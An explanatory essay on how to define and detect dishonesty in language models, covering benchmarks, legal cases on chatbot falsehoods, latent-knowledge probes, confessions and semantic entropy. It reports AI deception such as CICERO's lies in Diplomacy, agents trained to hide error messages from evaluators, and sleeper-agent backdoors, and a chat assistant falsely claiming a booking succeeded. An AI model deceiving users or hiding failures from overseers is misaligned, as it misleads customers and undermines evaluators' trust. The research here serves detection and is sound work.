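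An assistant that has merely learned to say yes about every camera can also give consistent answers. MASK would classify it as honest but inaccurate, like the assistant with the mistyped data sheet.

The definition of lying that Ren and colleagues adopt also requires an intention to make somebody believe the statement. They built this intention into the scenarios, for example by having the model write a press statement, and did not check for it separately. In a follow-up, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies. Its reports of having lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases, which gives the labels some support. But they tested only replies classified as honest or as lies, so the result doesn't support the labels in cases of no belief.

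### What separating honesty from accuracy achieves

Many earlier tests of "honesty" only measured whether answers were correct, so a model could appear more honest just by learning more facts. In MASK, the rank correlation between training compute and accuracy across 27 models was 0.87, while the correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60. A developer who saw only the rise in accuracy might wrongly conclude that larger models were more trustworthy under pressure. Dishonesty also needs a different remedy from ignorance, because giving a model more facts won't stop it from contradicting the facts it already has.

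But MASK's two scores don't cover every kind of misleading answer. MASK deliberately excludes misleading omissions, and it has no separate score for confident claims about things the model has no belief about. A test for contradicted beliefs about the product would miss most of the unsupported claims that Liang and colleagues found in their simulated shop when the data sheet did not specify a feature.

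### Systematic false beliefs

Other researchers define deception by its effects on the listener. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve some outcome other than truth. They say explicitly that the system need not have beliefs or goals. It only has to show a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs and makes sense as a way of promoting something else, such as winning a game or pleasing users.

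One of the main examples is CICERO, a program Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection against such an invasion, and told Germany it was ready to attack. The plan came before the promise, so there is good evidence that CICERO had information that contradicted what it told England.

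In another game, a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie, but they don't show that CICERO had any record of the fault. It may have produced a plausible excuse without any information about the real reason. Their definition doesn't depend on whether CICERO had that information, so it is useful for deciding whether players can trust the program but less useful for fixing it.

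One objection to such a definition is that it turns every persistent error into deception. Park and colleagues exclude accidental errors and distinguish deception from ordinary confabulation. Yet they include models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, because those models learned to imitate text rather than to tell the truth. Pretraining always rewards predicting text, so by that reasoning almost any mistake that a model learned from its training data and regularly repeats could count as deceptive.

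The definition is more defensible if the false belief has to help explain why the behaviour persists. One test is to change what the audience rewards. If customers started to prefer cautious answers and the developers retrained the assistant on their ratings, an assistant that says yes to win approval would stop saying yes. The assistant with the mistyped data sheet would keep repeating the error until somebody corrected the sheet. A misconception copied from the internet would also survive the change in customers' tastes unless raters noticed it, so this narrower definition counts it as an error and not as deception.

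Park and colleagues argue that debates about definitions are little comfort if AI systems are spreading false beliefs, and that society can respond to the harm before philosophers agree about machine minds. This is a good reason to measure the harm, but we can measure it without calling all of it deception. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as theirs, adds that the false beliefs must lead to an outcome that benefits the system. It is not obvious what benefits a camera assistant, which receives no reward after training.

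### Making people overestimate a policy

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical definition for cases in which human evaluators see only part of what a model does. Let G be the actual value of an outcome and G_obs the value that an evaluator would assign after seeing the available evidence. The overestimation error is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

The underestimation error E⁻ is defined like the overestimation error, but with G and G_obs exchanged. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the evaluator on average.

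In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the log contains no message about a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. An evaluator who is not suspicious enough rates the agent higher for hiding the error than for leaving it visible, and training on those ratings teaches the agent to hide errors.

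Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of two ways such training can go wrong. A policy's average apparent value minus its average actual value equals the evaluator's average overestimation minus their average underestimation. If no policy is best on both measures, the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower actual value than the policy that is actually best, so the gap between its two values is larger. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues use the term "overjustification" for a policy reducing underestimation at the expense of its actual value. For example, a student does this if she spends a whole meeting with her adviser proving how much work she has done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

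The proof assumes that the policy can observe everything relevant and only the evaluator lacks information. The definition also applies to a policy that has no information. In the earlier invented example, 60% of the camera assistant's answers were wrong in either style. Raters approved 20% of wrong answers in the plain style and 70% in the assertive style. If these rates represent how strongly raters believe an answer is right, the average overestimation is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for plain answers and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for assertive ones. Average approval also rises from 0.44 to 0.78, so the assertive style shows deceptive inflation relative to the plain one.

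This definition can also be too broad. Suppose the reference assistant has a correct data sheet, while the assistant under test has one that wrongly lists the camera as waterproof. Customers overestimate the second assistant's answer and like it more, so its honest mistake counts as deceptive inflation. Comparing policies that have the same information, such as one assistant before and after training on approval, solves this problem. If the error in the sheet misleads customers equally in both cases, it doesn't affect the difference between them.

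Lang and colleagues give examples in which evaluators overestimate even the best possible policy, so persistent overestimation alone does not meet their definition. The definition requires an increase in overestimation that also makes the policy look better to evaluators. This makes it a good measure of the effects of training on approval, but researchers can apply it only if they know the actual value of the outcomes.

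Whether to call the result "deception" is partly a matter of taste. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allowed for unintentional deception in 1977, but many philosophers prefer to call it "misleading" when someone causes a false belief unintentionally. That word seems better for the uninformed assistant, because it describes the effect on the customer without suggesting that the assistant knew the truth.

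### Recklessness in law

English law has long treated recklessness as a category between a known falsehood and an honest mistake. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which the directors had assumed it would get and the authorities largely refused. The House of Lords found no fraud, because the directors had honestly believed their statement. But Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it is true, or doesn't care whether it is true. He counted the third case, recklessness, as an instance of the second, because a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true can have no real belief in it.

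A salesman who calls a camera waterproof without knowing or caring whether it is would be reckless, although a customer suing him would also have to show that he meant her to rely on the claim and that she suffered a loss as a result. A salesman who trusted a mistyped data sheet would not be reckless, even if he was careless not to check it. But this kind of recklessness is a state of mind, so it doesn't obviously apply to a program.

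In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI programs, which do not have intentions as humans do. They propose objective standards, which judge conduct without establishing what an agent intended. They argue that the people who design, deploy and use the programs are responsible. A court could then consider whether a reasonable shop would have let an assistant answer questions about water without giving it the specifications, and would not have to decide what the assistant believed.

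Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to speak of intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents pursued goals persistently and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They don't think this requires making the system a legal person. Their approach might suit an agent that plans a betrayal, but it adds little when an assistant guesses.

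### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a category designed for language models, called "careless speech". A response to a factual prompt is careless speech if the system presents it as authoritative or correct but it contains errors or inventions, leaves out vital context, gives no indication of uncertainty, relies on a single viewpoint, or lacks accurate references.

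They prefer this term to "bullshit", which implies complete indifference to truth, because developers put some pressure on models to be truthful. They worry most about subtle errors that only an expert would notice, and about the slow damage these could do to science, education and public debate.

The category of careless speech is very broad. A correct answer can qualify because it cites no source, and so can a false answer based on a mistyped data sheet, even if the assistant consulted the sheet carefully. The word "careless" therefore describes the output and the provider's precautions more than any attitude of the model. Ignoring the model's attitude would be a serious fault in a definition of fraud, but it matters less here because Wachter and colleagues want providers to have a duty to reduce careless speech, and one can ask a company to reduce errors without accusing it of dishonesty.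 They found that EU law contained only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly for particular sectors, professions and public bodies. They considered the most promising precedent to be a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

### False chatbot statements in court

Courts have so far dealt mainly with more immediate harms, such as lost money and damaged reputations. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A British Columbia tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to compensate him. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent answers that sound like company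 policy.

In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich went further than the autocomplete ruling. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of the linked sources contained. The court treated the summary as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims. Its reasoning depends on whose words they were, not on whether anyone believed them. Google has challenged the ruling, according to *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (MediaPost, 2026).

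In American defamation law, a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness requires serious doubts about the statement, so carelessness is not enough. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes did not amount to knowing that this statement was probably false.

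The conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI tools may test that requirement further. Google failed to end the suit in July 2026, but the ruling does not find it liable (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses an unusual theory for proving actual malice in the case, which relies on statements a chatbot allegedly made against its own maker. A chatbot's account of what its maker knew would be weak evidence without supporting company records, since models can invent explanations even of how they did a simple sum.

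## Why methods for extracting hidden knowledge fail when there is none

Researchers can find out what a language model knows by reading its internal activity or training it to report on itself. These methods could expose an assistant that contradicts what it knows about a camera, but if it has no information about the camera, there is no hidden knowledge to extract.

### The guarded vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, calls the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. A part of the system called the predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches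 for actions that lead to footage they like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the chosen one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

To find out, the developers could add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on easy cases in which people can tell what happened. But two different reporters would answer all the easy questions correctly. The direct translator puts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

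As long as people label every training case correctly, the honest reporter and the human simulator get the same score, so training does not favor the honest one. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

These methods assume that the predictor has the relevant knowledge. In the vault example, this is a reasonable assumption because the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong and the model knows it is wrong. A solution therefore only has to rule out answers that the model clearly knows are worse than some alternative. They acknowledge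 that a person might think of a form of tampering that fools the AI too, in which case the direct translator would also answer incorrectly.

There is no such reason to expect the uninformed camera assistant to have hidden knowledge. Its training rewarded it for pleasing customers, which it could do without predicting what water does to any camera.

An honest reporter attached to this assistant should answer "I don't know" or give a probability no more confident than the assistant's information supports. This follows from the direct translator's task, which in Christiano and colleagues' simplified model is to convert the predictor's probabilities for many facts into answers. If those probabilities don't favour either answer, an honest report shouldn't either. A human simulator would instead report that the camera is waterproof, because a customer would conclude that from the assistant's assertive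 reply.

### The information limit

Information theory makes the problem exact. Let T be the truth about a camera, either waterproof or not. Let H be everything inside the model that varies from one camera to another, including anything that the right question would bring out of its parameters. Let f(H) be the result of any procedure that uses only H, such as a probe's score or the model's answer to a follow-up question. The mutual information I(T; H) measures, in bits, how much learning H reduces uncertainty about T on average. Then

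I(T; f(H)) ≤ I(T; H)

By the data processing inequality, f(H) can't contain more information about T than H does. H determines f(H), so learning both reveals no more about T than learning H alone. The information about T in H therefore equals the information about T in f(H) plus whatever f(H) left out, which can't be negative. A procedure can lose information about the truth or make it easier to use, but it can't create any.

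When I(T; H) is zero, the probability that a camera is waterproof is the same whatever state the model is in. Suppose that 40 of 100 cameras are waterproof and that the assistant's internal state is unrelated to which ones. If a readout answers "waterproof" for a share q of the cameras, the share it gets right is, on average,

0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q

The best choice is q = 0, which means always answering "not waterproof" and being right 60% of the time. This beats the 40% accuracy of an assistant that always says yes. But the improvement comes from the investigator's knowledge of the base rate, and the readout has extracted nothing about any particular camera.

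The limit doesn't apply to a procedure that uses facts from outside the model, such as looking up the answer in the camera's manual. It is also probably rare in practice for a model to have no information at all about the answer, because a camera's name or price often hints at whether it is waterproof.

### A probability without a verdict

Now suppose that the assistant's internal state registers one useful clue, which is whether the manufacturer describes the camera as rugged.

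| Internal state | Waterproof | Not waterproof | Probability of being waterproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers "rugged" | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Does not | 5 | 45 | 10% |

The best yes-or-no readout now gets 80 cameras right. On average, the state contains about 0.30 of the 0.97 bits of information needed to determine whether a camera is waterproof. For a rugged camera, a readout can recover the 70% chance that it is waterproof, but not whether it is. No probe could separate the 35 waterproof rugged cameras from the other 15, because the assistant's relevant state is the same for all 50.

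If the assistant calls one of those 15 cameras waterproof, there is no hidden "no" for an investigator to find. A readout can reveal at most that the assistant sounded more certain than its information allowed. If the assistant instead confidently calls a camera without the rugged label waterproof, its internal state supports only a 10% probability that the camera is waterproof. A readout could reasonably flag that answer, although the flag would be wrong for 5 of the 50 cameras.

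### The probe that worked on a backdoor

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as Cheang and colleagues did. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC doesn't mean a detector can settle individual cases. In the example above, ranking the cameras by the two probabilities gives an AUROC of 0.81 for identifying waterproof ones.

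In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a simple method for detecting a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appears in its prompt. The method needs only two short texts in which somebody asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. The difference between the model's internal activity on the two texts gives a direction, and the detector scores each program by how far the model's activity lies along that direction. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.3%.

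Wen and colleagues tried a stronger version of the method. They replaced the single direction with a small neural network, tested many settings and model layers, and reported the best score. The method still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it was not much better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. Choosing the best of many results favours the detector, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the weak result.

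The RLHF-trained model may have had no information about which of its outputs were wrong, but the test can't establish this, because the probe was trained on a contrast about helpfulness, not about whether a program works. That contrast might well pick up the difference between the sleeper agent's normal and sabotage modes, but training on approval doesn't create such modes. The RLHF-trained model could have had some information about its bugs in a form unrelated to helpfulness, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled programs might have found it.

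Wen and colleagues conclude more narrowly that success at detecting deliberately implanted behaviour is a poor guide to success at detecting misleading outputs that nobody intended. This holds whether or not the model knew about its errors. It also depends little on the disputed training setup, because a probe that fails on a poorly informed model has still failed to detect misleading outputs.

### A failed probe with the truth still present

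*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can fail even when the information is there. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the true value and rivals the opposite, until it answered falsely in every test with a rival. A probe trained to read the true value in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals.

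This result does not necessarily mean that the model had learned to suppress the truth. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the game requires are always identical, so the probe could have learned to detect either. The two are always opposites in conversations with rivals, so a probe that had learned to detect the required answer would rank nearly every case backwards. When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it scored 1.000 on the same internal activity.

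The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled ones with rivals, so separating the truth from the required answer may not explain all of the improvement. The model also had the secret value in its prompt, and the probe may have read a copy of it. Jayabahu claims only that the truth could still be recovered, not that the model believed or used it.

A score of 0.006 also differs greatly from Wen and colleagues' result. Reversing the probe's ranking would give 0.994, so its scores contained almost perfect information about the truth. A score near 0.5 cannot be corrected this way. We would expect such a score if the model knew nothing, but also if the probe were measuring the wrong thing.

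### A probe that learns the task itself

The opposite error is to credit a model with knowledge that the probe acquired when it was trained. Suppose that the camera assistant's internal activity represents each camera's price and weight, but the assistant has never connected either with being waterproof. An investigator trains a probe on that activity, using thousands of cameras labelled as waterproof or not. The probe learns that heavy, expensive cameras are usually waterproof, and it predicts well which new cameras are.

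Here I(T; H) is above zero, so the result doesn't violate the information limit. But the probe made the connection, using information that the assistant had not combined itself. Nothing about water resistance guides the assistant's answers, so this is not a belief in the sense used earlier. The risk grows with the power of the probe and the number of labelled examples, which is one reason researchers often prefer simple linear probes.

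One safeguard is to test how well a classifier can do without any access to the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for well-known probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, using a classifier that sees only the wording of each statement. This classifier scored close to chance on most of the sets of true and false statements. In one test, after training on comparisons between numbers, it was right 49% of the time on Spanish–English translations. The probes of models with 13 and 70 billion parameters were both right 97% of the time on the same test, so giveaway words can't explain their success there.

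Results were worse in another test, where the wording classifier and the probes were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller. The wording classifier got every test statement wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe was right only 7% of the time, and the larger model's probe 55%. Swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses which statements are true, so the smaller model's probe had probably learned something about the numbers or their order rather than about truth in general.

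A wording classifier can rule out only shortcuts based on wording. A model's activity may also represent many facts about the world, which the classifier lacks and a probe could combine on its own. A stronger check is to change the activity that the probe uses and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

### Searching for truth without labels

Labels create a further problem, because people can label only the facts that they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. It then looks for a direction in the model's activity that gives the two statements consistent and confident probabilities. If these are p⁺ for the yes statement and p⁻ for the no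 statement, the method minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. Without the second term, the method could satisfy the formula by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

On average across five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when the researchers used the models' own output probabilities. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers tried to mislead the models with examples of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82% on it. These results were promising evidence that a model's activity could contain better answers than its output.

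Burns and colleagues stated that their method needs the model's activity to contain enough information about the answers that a small probe trained with labels could find them. When this isn't true, the formula penalizes an honest result more than a false but confident pair of answers, which gets a penalty of 0. A model that knows nothing should have p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5, which gets a penalty of 0.25, and the 70% probability for a rugged camera gets 0.09.

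*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss formula can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For any such property, p⁺ can be set to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions that have it, and the reverse for questions that don't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The proof shows only that the formula doesn't favor the truth, not that CCS will find an irrelevant property in practice.

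They then showed that this does happen. They added "Banana" to a random half of a set of prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two similar methods fell to chance accuracy at classifying the reviews, and many runs of CCS perfectly detected which word was present. In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion.

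Information about the reviews was still present in these experiments, but something else was more prominent. When a model doesn't know the truth, the truth isn't there to find at all. Applied to the camera assistant, such a method might find the answer the customer hopes for and present it as what the assistant secretly believes.

### True, false and neither

More recent work has tried to build probes that can detect missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified those about invented things as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that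 a score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe is ambiguous, because the uncertainty may come from either the model or the probe.

Their alternative uses separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", and combines them into three probabilities. It classified statements better than the two-way probes and transferred better to new subjects. But an invented city is an easy case of ignorance. A detector might detect unfamiliar names but miss that a model lacks one particular fact about a famous camera. The labels also count every real false statement as false, including ones about obscure towns that the model may never have encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge.

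Probes have particular trouble with answers that defer to a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a supposed expert's preferred answer and collected cases in which the model switched to that answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional characters, worked well across those kinds but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so the other probes' failure didn't mean that the information was absent.

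Later training seems to have made this problem worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the deferential answers in the pretrained-only model and 0.62 in the chat model. Ying and colleagues treat the model's original answer as its true belief, but on a hard question it may have been a guess. In that case, the model deferred by switching from one guess to another, and a probe might still detect the deference even though there was no hidden truth.

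Even on simple facts, a probe's results depend on technical choices, such as which layer of the model it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards, but up to the tenth layer they ranked statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change in the source of the questions caused failures, while switching between formal and informal language mostly didn't. One failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, though failure by many well-designed probes would be stronger evidence.

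### Confessions

Another approach is to train the model to report its own faults. In December 2025, OpenAI described experiments with "confessions", in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user and then, on request, writes a separate report. The report lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating does not reduce that reward.

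In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. It had written in its private reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure, and in its confession it reported breaking the rule. This is a favourable case for the method because the model could recount the words.

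Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model had broken instructions in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations. Almost all the failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

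This is to be expected given the information limit. Removing the penalty for honesty can get a model to report what it has noticed, but it can't make the model notice a mistake it has no way to detect. OpenAI suggests that confessions become honest because a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a convincing invented one. This is plausible when the model has access to what it did, but less so when it has no information about its own method, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it had added two numbers.

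Confessions could still help with some forms of ignorance. The assistant in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop could often detect that a data sheet left out a feature, so it might confess that it had no basis for saying the product had it. An assistant that was wrongly confident in its answer, and whose prompt gave no sign of missing information, would not detect a mistake to confess. OpenAI calls its work on confessions a proof of concept, and the tests were too small and artificial to show how often a deployed model would miss its mistakes.

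### Where extraction still helps

Extraction is most useful when a model has information that its answer doesn't reflect. Gekhman and colleagues found models that had right answers but never gave them. Similarly, a booking assistant that claims success just after receiving an error message has information that contradicts its claim.

Probes can also detect some guesses without recovering the right answer. Cheang and colleagues found this for errors that a model made without any strong association. Detecting such an error shows that the model was not drawing on anything it had learned about the subject, which gives a developer reason to look for missing information before looking for dishonesty. But when Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on a mixture of these guesses and errors caused by misleading associations, the AUROC for Llama's guesses fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

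To show that a model lacks a fact, an investigator needs a method that would probably have found the fact if the model had it. The investigator could test a method by giving the camera assistant the correct specification in some conversations and withholding it in others, then checking that the method recovers the truth only when the specification is present. If the method passes, its failure on other cameras would be stronger evidence that the assistant lacks the fact. But a fact stated in the prompt is probably easier to extract than one learned in training, so a method could pass this test and still miss something the assistant learned from a manual.

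## Reducing convincing errors when the model cannot tell it is wrong

A readout can't recover a fact that a model lacks, but developers can still make the model's errors rarer or easier to catch. They can change what training rewards, measure how much the model's answers vary, check those answers with something other than the model, or help the people who judge them.

### Ratings given after the outcome

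A customer who rates a shop's AI assistant at the end of a chat is rating it partly on how she expects the product to perform. If the assistant told her that a camera would survive snorkelling, she may expect it to, so the assistant can improve its rating by raising her expectations. Liang and colleagues propose to remove this incentive by delaying the rating, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. Another language model, called a "world model", then simulates what happens next, and the customer rates the service after learning whether the product met her needs.

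The world model can run without access to the conversation. The assistant's claims may then affect whether the customer buys the camera, but not whether the simulated camera leaks.

Purchase scores in the simulated shop ranged from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1, with 0 for buying nothing. Llama-2-7b averaged −0.71 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training on delayed ones. The world model in these runs was the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but the score was still 0.12 when the assistant's own model took its place.

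They also had 200 people shop with versions of Llama-3-8b trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two assistants about equally before they learned the outcome, so a shop that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. But a language model gave all the ratings used in training. People tested only the finished assistants, by choosing from a few fixed questions and reading replies generated in advance.

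Delayed ratings can help even if the assistant doesn't know the answer. Suppose a customer's rating equals her purchase score, and she buys the camera if the assistant says yes but buys nothing if it says "I don't know". If 40% of the cameras without specifications are waterproof, the average rating is at most 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for a yes and 0 for "I don't know". Training would teach the assistant to admit ignorance without teaching it anything about a particular camera. But if 70% were waterproof, a yes could average 0.4, and the assistant would keep saying yes and misleading three customers in ten. The break-even point is 50%, the same as under Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with a threshold of 50%.

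The method needs a source for the simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that a world model's mistakes do little harm to the assistant's incentives, because the assistant can't influence them. That is right about manipulation, but if the world model wrongly treats every rugged camera as waterproof, training will reward the assistant for making the same mistake. This is especially likely if the world model and the assistant are the same model.

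A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in value between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ is the factor that reduces the weight of each further step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 10. The bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation that covers only the first week would miss a camera seal that fails in its second summer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not suit decisions whose consequences unfold over many stages.

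### When to decline

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over abstaining when appropriate. Penalizing wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile, but the model must still identify which questions to decline.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 50, but can't tell the two groups apart. Its average chance of being right is 52.5%. If the penalty rule sets a threshold of 50%, the model does best by answering everything, including the 50 questions it nearly always gets wrong. At a threshold of 75%, it does best by declining everything, including the 50 it could answer well. If it could tell the groups apart, it would answer only the questions in the first group at either threshold.

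Teaching a model to decline by example has the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues found that Llama, when taught this way, still answered most questions on which an association misled it.

### Semantic entropy

One possible sign of error is how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure this variation by meaning rather than exact wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France.

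Their method has three steps. The model first answers the question several times, with chance affecting its choice of words. Another language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the researchers calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The standard version calculates p(c) from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answers. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group as p(c), so it also works for models whose word probabilities aren't available. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

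Suppose an assistant answers a question about a camera's maximum depth ten times. Four answers give 5 metres, three give 10 metres, two give 15 and one gives 30. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. If nine answers give 10 metres and one gives 5, the entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 nats

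Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30 nats, and ten identical ones would give 0.

The formula uses no information about the camera, so the entropy is 0.33 whether or not the answers are right. If the true limit is 10 metres, that value correctly suggests that the assistant's usual answer is reliable. If the camera isn't waterproof at all, all ten answers are wrong. An assistant that says "10 metres" every time scores a perfect 0, whether it read the manual or learned the figure from an advertisement for a different camera.

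Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, Llama 2 gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time they asked. They say the method doesn't address errors that a model makes consistently. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy based on the exact wording scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687. The wrong answers in these tests included consistent errors, so the method's AUROC for confabulations alone is probably higher.

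For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 fairly obscure people and extracted 150 factual claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Semantic entropy also raises false alarms. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method put these in separate groups and classified the answer as a confabulation.

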